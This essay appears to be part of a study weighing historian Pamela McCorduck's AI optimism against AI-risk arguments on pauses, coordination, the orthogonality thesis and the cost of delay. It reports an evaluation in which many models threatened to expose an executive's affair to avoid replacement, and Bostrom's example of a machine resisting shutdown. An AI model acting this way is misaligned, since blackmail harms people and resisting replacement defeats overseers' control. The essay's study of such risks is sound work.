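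As of December 2026, the technical half of this forecast looks wrong. The leading models are general-purpose, and a single one can write software, prove new theorems and work alone on a task that would take a skilled person a day or more. No AI has endangered humankind so far, but one reason the panel gave for its reassurance, that no machines pursued long-term goals, is much weaker now.

McCorduck also misdescribed what the panel had studied, listing warfare and criminal uses of AI among the report's topics. Her list closely follows the one that Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, drew up for the whole hundred-year program. The 2016 panel focused on life in a typical North American city and therefore excluded military uses. Horvitz's plan also covered loss of control of AI, including whether it was possible, how it might happen and what could make it less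 likely. None of the eight areas that the panel examined, which included transportation, health care and entertainment, was devoted to those questions. McCorduck therefore took comfort about human extinction from a report that was mostly about other subjects. Even if the panel was right about the years up to 2030, its finding would be little evidence about 2050.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, she gave her own reasons for being no fan of the "singularity," the idea that machines will one day overtake humans and everything will change. She argued that machines had been smarter than people in some ways since the adding machine, so the two would never meet at a crossroads like Oedipus and his father. This is a reasonable objection to a sudden takeover, but it doesn't rule out a gradual one, and Horvitz's plan had mentioned fears of both.

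In the same conversation she refused to predict when breakthroughs would come, because AI had surprised her too often. She said the algorithm behind deep learning dated from 1986, but computers weren't good enough to use it until decades later. Her modesty was sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with calling catastrophe "remote." If she meant that it was far off, she was making the kind of forecast she had just declined to make. She may have meant that it was improbable, but then she needed some argument about how very capable machines would behave. She came nearest to one in *AI Is Already Here, For Good Or Bad* (McCorduck, 2020), an excerpt from the memoir, where she said she didn't much worry that smarter minds would want her niche, but gave no reason why they wouldn't.

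She sounded less sure with Rutt. She told him that AI could turn out horrible or fabulous, and that she held both views even though they contradicted each other. She also said AI could be very destructive if people weren't careful. The two views don't contradict each other, since a technology can have a good chance of going well and a real chance of going terribly, but she didn't say how large she thought each chance was.

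### The calm and the alarmed

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, held a meeting on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research. McCorduck used Nietzsche's terms to compare the institute with AI100. She called AI100 Apollonian, meaning rational and measured, and the institute's public face Dionysian, meaning ecstatic, extreme and drawn to destruction. She was referring to public warnings that AI meant "calling up the demons" or the end of the human race, and to a comparison of AI with atomic weapons by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written an important AI textbook.

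That summer Musk, Russell and the physicist Stephen Hawking promoted an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. McCorduck thought it sloppily written and full of loopholes. She asked who would enact the ban, who would enforce it and with what penalties, and whether it would make exceptions for national defense.

Anyone drafting a treaty would have to answer these questions, but an open letter can call on governments to write a law without setting out its terms. Selman, whom McCorduck would have counted as Apollonian, also supported the idea of a ban. He thought AI researchers could reach consensus on banning autonomous lethal drones, though he expected much more difficulty in restricting the underlying technologies, such as face recognition. McCorduck took the weapons seriously. In one endnote she invited readers to lose sleep over an essay about killer robots. In another she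 summarized the opposing argument of Evan Ackerman, a writer at *IEEE Spectrum*, that no ban could stop people from arming cheap robots, so engineers should make such robots behave ethically.

Horvitz, who had helped organize the Puerto Rico meeting, was more generous than she was. He told her that the institute and AI100 had related but distinct goals. The institute dealt with safety and the fear of AI, while AI100 looked at a wider range of effects on society. He said AI100 was interested in both runaway AI and the psychology of how people respond to smart machines. In his 2014 plan, he had written that anxieties about losing control deserved attention "even if they are unwarranted." Researchers might show that the feared outcomes couldn't happen, or find ways to make them less likely.

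Horvitz's approach is better because it leaves open whether the fear is justified. McCorduck's labels describe how people worry, and people can be loud or calm about a real danger. She partly recognized this. She noted that Nietzsche thought people needed both sides of their nature, reported that the institute had given out $7 million in research grants within six months, and recommended an "admirable" book by Max Tegmark, one of its founders. But she introduced the institute as "a bright flash of male-gaze egos," and readers could easily conclude that they didn't need to consider its arguments.

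### The male gaze

The film critic Laura Mulvey coined the phrase "the male gaze" in 1975. She argued that films usually tell their stories from a man's point of view and calm male viewers' anxieties by keeping women passive. McCorduck found that she could replace "women" with "AI" in many of Mulvey's sentences. She argued that men were content with AI as an object, but that the idea that it might act for itself threatened their control.

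She was ruder on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where she said these men had always been the smartest on the block and wanted to stamp out something that might be smarter.

The argument could partly explain why takeover got headlines while discrimination got less attention. A rich and famous man is unlikely to be refused a loan or go to prison because of a biased program, so he may find it easier to worry about machines that outthink him. McCorduck also observed that very few women had joined the alarm. But by her own figures, women wrote fewer than a fifth of the papers at leading AI conferences, so few women would have been prominent in this debate whatever they thought.

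Attributing the fear to the male gaze doesn't show whether it is justified, and her theories about Weizenbaum's motives have the same flaw. The comparison with women also assumes what she needed to show. Men who feared women's independence were wrong because women are people with a right to run their own lives, and their freedom was no catastrophe for anyone. The two sides disagree about whether independent machines would be equally harmless.

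Her own account of bias makes the problem worse, because if programs absorb the assumptions of the men who build them, an autonomous AI might also absorb their liking for control. She came close to saying so to Fridman when she asked whether people could give such machines ethics and empathy, or whether the machines would turn out like the men of past centuries. She advised waiting to see. Yet earlier in the interview, while discussing *Frankenstein*, she had said people have good reason to fear what they create, because it can get out of hand.

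### The danger nobody has imagined

McCorduck told Fridman that her one worry was what people couldn't anticipate. Something would come out of AI, she said, and everyone would realize they weren't prepared for it. She was more confident of this than of any particular disaster. In the memoir, she wrote that trials no one could yet foresee "will surely emerge," and that people hardly knew how to meet the ones they could see.

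*The Artificial Intelligence Historian* (2021), a tribute published on a computer science blog after her death, replied that we can only talk about the things we can imagine now. It used self-driving cars as a test case. Anyone could already see the early mishaps and imagine more like them, but the tribute asked whether anyone could predict a problem with driverless traffic as a whole if nobody had yet thought of the specific form it would take.

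The reply is fair, because an engineer can't tell what to fix from an unspecified worry. Such a worry can still justify some general precautions, such as introducing systems gradually, watching for surprises and keeping the ability to withdraw the systems. McCorduck's plan for privacy, in which people would revise the rules after each failure, is one such precaution.

Her greatest worry also weakens her claim that the destruction of humanity was unlikely. She could only have been judging the causes that she or her experts had thought of. If the most serious dangers are ones nobody is smart enough to imagine, some of them may also destroy humanity, and she had no basis for calling those unlikely.

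## Do her reasons for going ahead withstand the arguments of AI-risk writers?

McCorduck could have been wrong about the odds of catastrophe and still right that people should build AI. She gave four reasons for going ahead. She argued that nobody can stop AI and that earlier technological revolutions turned out well. She shared the view of the field's pioneers that more intelligence is like more virtue. She also pointed out that AI could save people who are now dying. Writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, have answers to each of these reasons, though they were rarely responding to her.

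McCorduck had read the best known of the AI-risk writers, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Superintelligence* (2014) asks what would happen if people built a machine far more intelligent than themselves in nearly every field, and how they might prevent it from ending in disaster. In her memoir, McCorduck called the book "a crackling study" and agreed that a profound challenge lay ahead. Bostrom thought meeting that challenge was the essential task of the age, while she thought it was one of several essential tasks, and that saving the planet, preserving democracy and relieving inequality were at least as important. However, a disaster on the scale Bostrom described would also put an end to those efforts.

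McCorduck objected most directly to the idea that AI is unnatural or inhuman. She thought making it was natural, "quintessentially human" and inevitable. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on AI being unnatural or inhuman. Natural things such as smallpox can be harmful, and people acting from very human motives can build something that does what none of them wanted. She also called complete control "a brittle illusion," which a reader of Bostrom would take as a reason to slow down.

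### Can anyone stop it?

McCorduck imagined someone asking why we can't just pull the plug, and replied, "Who's we?" Researchers work on AI in many countries, and she expected no nation to give it up alone because it would fall badly behind. She quoted Feigenbaum, who called AI the manifest destiny of computing, and argued that giving up AI would mean giving up computers and going back to index cards in shoeboxes. A halt would require a worldwide consensus, carefully considered over a long period.

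This describes a coordination problem. Suppose two countries each prefer to keep building regardless of what the other does, because a country that stops alone loses its position. Both will build, even if each would rather that both stopped. That doesn't make stopping together impossible, and countries have sometimes solved such problems with treaties and inspections. McCorduck partly conceded this when she wrote that a consensus "might possibly build." The shoeboxes are irrelevant, because a country could refuse to train much more powerful systems and still keep its telephones.

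McCorduck knew that the 2009 Asilomar panel was modeled on the biologists' meeting of 1975, but she didn't discuss what the biologists had done. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Scientists held off until the Asilomar meeting the following February, which let most of the work resume under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Competing scientists did stop together, and quickly, but there were few of them, most depended on public grants, and they gave up only some months of work. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that people can pause to write safety rules, but much weaker evidence that rival powers would give up a technology they expect to decide their wealth and security.

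In November 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading companies in the AI race, tried a small delay. Its head, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but he also wanted to slow down. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his announcement that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei thought six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

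The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of this delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group considered a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research would continue while the pretraining waits. A rule that kept every new AI model out of AI research for its first 60 to 90 days would do more, postponing the full automation of that research by about two months. These modeled estimates are highly uncertain, but they support McCorduck's belief that one group acting alone achieves little.

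Lifland accepts something close to her premise and draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause is partly meant to show China that the offer is serious. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei also wants coordination with China, and he praised the White House for steps toward a hotline on AI incidents. A hotline is much less than a treaty, but Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their missiles.

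The best defense of McCorduck is that such a deal might not hold. In his 2012 reply to commentators on *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers considered a proposal for an "AI Nanny" that would stop anyone from building more advanced systems until people understood the risks. He doubted that the world could coordinate well enough, and warned that a single rogue project could leave everyone worse off than if nobody had tried. He also thought it was probably inevitable that someone would release a system more intelligent than humans.

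Even if AI is inevitable, people can still affect when it arrives and how carefully it is developed. McCorduck's argument therefore works against someone who wants to renounce AI forever, but is weak against someone who wants to delay it by ten years for more safety research.

### Three good revolutions out of three

In "The Male Gaze," McCorduck cited the agricultural and industrial revolutions as examples of revolutions that had left people better off on balance. In "Dissenters" she also counted the scientific revolution. She granted that AI might break the pattern, and said that for the moment "we can only guess."

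The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for guesses of this kind. Suppose that every revolution has the same unknown chance of turning out well, and that before looking at the record, you consider every value of that chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *s* good outcomes in *n* revolutions, the probability that the next one will turn out well is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For three good outcomes in three, the rule gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 percent. Without the scientific revolution, it gives 75 percent.

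Even the higher figure leaves a 20 percent chance that the AI revolution does more harm than good. Many of the bad outcomes would be much milder than extinction, and the rule doesn't show how much of the 20 percent belongs to each. But 20 percent is too high to support her view that the destruction of humanity is remote. She would have needed 98 good revolutions in a row to reach 99 percent by this rule.

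Someone could get a higher number by starting with more faith in technology, but the optimism would then come from that assumption rather than from history. Another way is to count smaller inventions, such as vaccines and the printing press. Thirty good ones out of thirty would give 31/32, or about 97 percent. McCorduck couldn't easily use this method, because she called AI a "once-in-human-history phenomenon," and the more exceptional AI is, the less we can learn about it from the record of vaccines.

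The record itself also has a problem, because people can count only the revolutions that humanity survived. If an earlier one had killed everyone, nobody would be here to report it, so the record could never include an extinction. Bostrom and Carl Shulman raised a similar doubt about evolution, as Chalmers explains. Intelligent life might have been extremely unlikely to evolve, but any creature able to ask how likely it was would live in a place where it had evolved.

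Past revolutions also did more good than harm partly because later generations benefited. McCorduck mentions the master weavers whose skills lost their value to machines. One of them was the father of Andrew Carnegie, who became one of the richest men in the world. Benefits to later generations can't make up for a catastrophe that leaves no descendants.

People have predicted ruin from many machines and have mostly been wrong. That record still gives some support to McCorduck's case for going ahead, so anyone who expects worse from AI should explain how it differs from earlier machines. The usual explanation is that AI can pursue goals.

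### Is more intelligence like more virtue?

The pioneers of AI expected machines to become smarter than people, and McCorduck wrote that they saw this as a great benefit because more intelligence was "like more virtue." She put herself in the same tradition, but in another chapter of the memoir she called this idea an "unexamined belief" of hers and mentioned it alongside her naive early hopes. She didn't fully abandon it, since her closing pages describe enhanced intelligence as wisdom.

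Bostrom denies any such link. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning whatever an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means roughly skill in prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In his best-known example, a machine's final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Making it smarter gives it better ways to get paperclips, including ways to stop people from switching it off, but no reason to want anything else. It might understand human morality perfectly well without being moved by it.

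McCorduck herself gave evidence for this. She noted that great ethical thinkers of the past had ferociously supported slavery and misogyny. The Facebook managers who had made her so angry were also presumably intelligent.

Philosophers influenced by Kant reply that reason itself commits any fully rational being to respecting others, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that it ought to treat people well. If they are right, the thesis fails for the most rational minds. But most people would not want to risk humanity's survival on a disputed ethical theory, and a machine could be superb at engineering without being rational in Kant's demanding sense.

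A more modest reply seems better. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, but developers don't choose goals at random. They train models on human writing and reward them for being helpful and honest. The question then is how well this training works, which people can test.

Anthropic reported a discouraging test in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Its researchers gave sixteen leading models from several companies access to the email of fictional firms. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the replacement.

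McCorduck could find some comfort in the fact that the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and that Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test. Still, the experiment shows that developers can't count on good conduct to come with ability, even though it doesn't show that intelligence leads to vice.

Around the time of *Machines Who Think*, Herbert Simon asked McCorduck whether she would accept it if "beasties" carried on human values flawlessly. He was surprised that she didn't say no at once. Her openness is attractive, but Bostrom's concern is whether machines would carry on those values flawlessly. Chalmers raised a related concern in reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that contracts and ordinary law could keep the peace between people and superior machines. He argued that the machines would have little reason to respect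 human law unless their values were enough like ours, and that even then it was far from clear that they would respect it, citing the history of invaders and indigenous peoples.

McCorduck asked why anyone would build smarter machines that might not share our values. In the memoir she turned from that question to how old and persistent the wish for such machines is. That wish may explain why people build them, but it doesn't make them safe.

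### The cost of waiting

McCorduck's most concrete reason for going ahead with AI came from Eric Horvitz, who pointed out that 40,000 patients a year die in preventable medical accidents. She added that thousands more people die every day on the roads, and that millions in India have retinal diseases that AI could easily diagnose before they cause blindness.

People who argue for caution sometimes forget these deaths, but they have to be compared with the lives that caution might save. Suppose that AI would prevent all 40,000 medical deaths a year as soon as it arrived, so that a year's delay would lead to 40,000 deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. The delay would therefore save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in 200,000 (40,000 divided by eight billion). Counting people who haven't been born yet would make the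 required reduction even smaller.

She could fairly object that this leaves out most of the lives at stake. If 3,000 people die on the roads each day and AI could save all of them too, the break-even point rises to about 0.014 percentage points. Disease kills many more people. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, and anyone who thought the total risk was lower than that could not justify the delay on these terms. However, no one expects AI to abolish death next year, and Amodei, despite his father's death, argued in the same essay for slowing down.

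A more serious objection is that delay might not reduce the risk at all. If careful developers wait while careless ones catch up, the patients die and extinction becomes more likely as well. Waiting helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. Lifland doubts that researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, so a single year might accomplish little. Once someone has an opinion on how much delay raises or lowers the chance of extinction, Horvitz's figure of 40,000 deaths will rarely change whether they favor delay.

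Most of McCorduck's examples don't require the dangerous kind of AI. A program that examines retinas or catches a wrong dose doesn't need to be able to run a company or design its own successor. A government could encourage such programs while holding back the most powerful general models. It would give up some benefits, because general models may also speed up the search for new drugs, but Indian patients could still get the retinal screening that can save their sight.

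She also thought it "unseemly" for privileged people to bar research that might bring knowledge and abundance to the majority who lack them. Her objection is a good reason to distrust comfortable people who find progress distasteful. But the poor would also die in a catastrophe, and they have had no more say in building AI than they would have in stopping it.

### What others have made of her

Risk writers seem never to have examined McCorduck's optimism at any length. The closest they came to an exchange with her was in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) set out the argument for the intelligence explosion that Horvitz's panel had doubted. McCorduck wrote one of the responses, which she later summarized as saying that the people who eventually faced the problem would be best placed to solve it.

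They will certainly know more, but they may have less time and fewer choices. In his reply, Chalmers argued that even a 1 percent chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it now. He was answering other commentators who wanted to discuss something else, but his point also applies to McCorduck. He counted her among the eleven or so contributors who leaned toward expecting a singularity or at least discussed it sympathetically, which is a little surprising, since she wrote in her memoir that the idea had always struck her as simplistic.

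Theodore Roszak, a historian of the counterculture, is a less promising critic of McCorduck than he might seem. Publishers Weekly describes his 1986 book, *The Cult of Information*, as an attack on the overselling of computers, with the futurologists Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt among its targets. Roszak thought that ideas have living meanings and produce convictions, which machines would never have. McCorduck's enthusiasm is an obvious target for this argument, but the argument is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's. If machines can't really think, both her hopes and much of the fear of superintelligence are foolish.

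Historians have mainly used her as a source. The University of Cambridge's *Works Cited*, from a project on the history of AI, lists *Machines Who Think* without comment. Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, used the book's anniversary to revisit the field's origins, quoting Simon on how AI and operations research, the mathematical study of management problems, separated after about 1960. A review in *AI & Society*, *Pamela McCorduck and A.K. Peters (eds): Machines who think* (2004), described her decision to reprint the book unchanged as brave in a field with so many hopes and disappointments.

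The tributes published after McCorduck's death in 2021 praised her character and her work as a historian, but they did not address whether she was right to be hopeful about AI. Slashdot's *Pamela McCorduck, Historian of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 80* reposted part of the New York Times obituary, which called her history of the field groundbreaking. Carnegie Mellon's *Pamela McCorduck's Contributions to the Birth of AI Continued Through Her Generosity* (Aupperlee, 2021) remembered her as kind and open-minded. *The Artificial Intelligence Historian* credited her with helping to make AI real by writing its history.

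The Computer History Museum came closer to judging her outlook when its editors, introducing McCorduck's closing pages in 2020, praised her "principled refusal" to side with either salvation or destruction. She refused to predict, but she did take a side. Shortly after the point where the museum's excerpt stops, she writes that AI might destroy us as a species, that she is still an optimist, and that people should continue.
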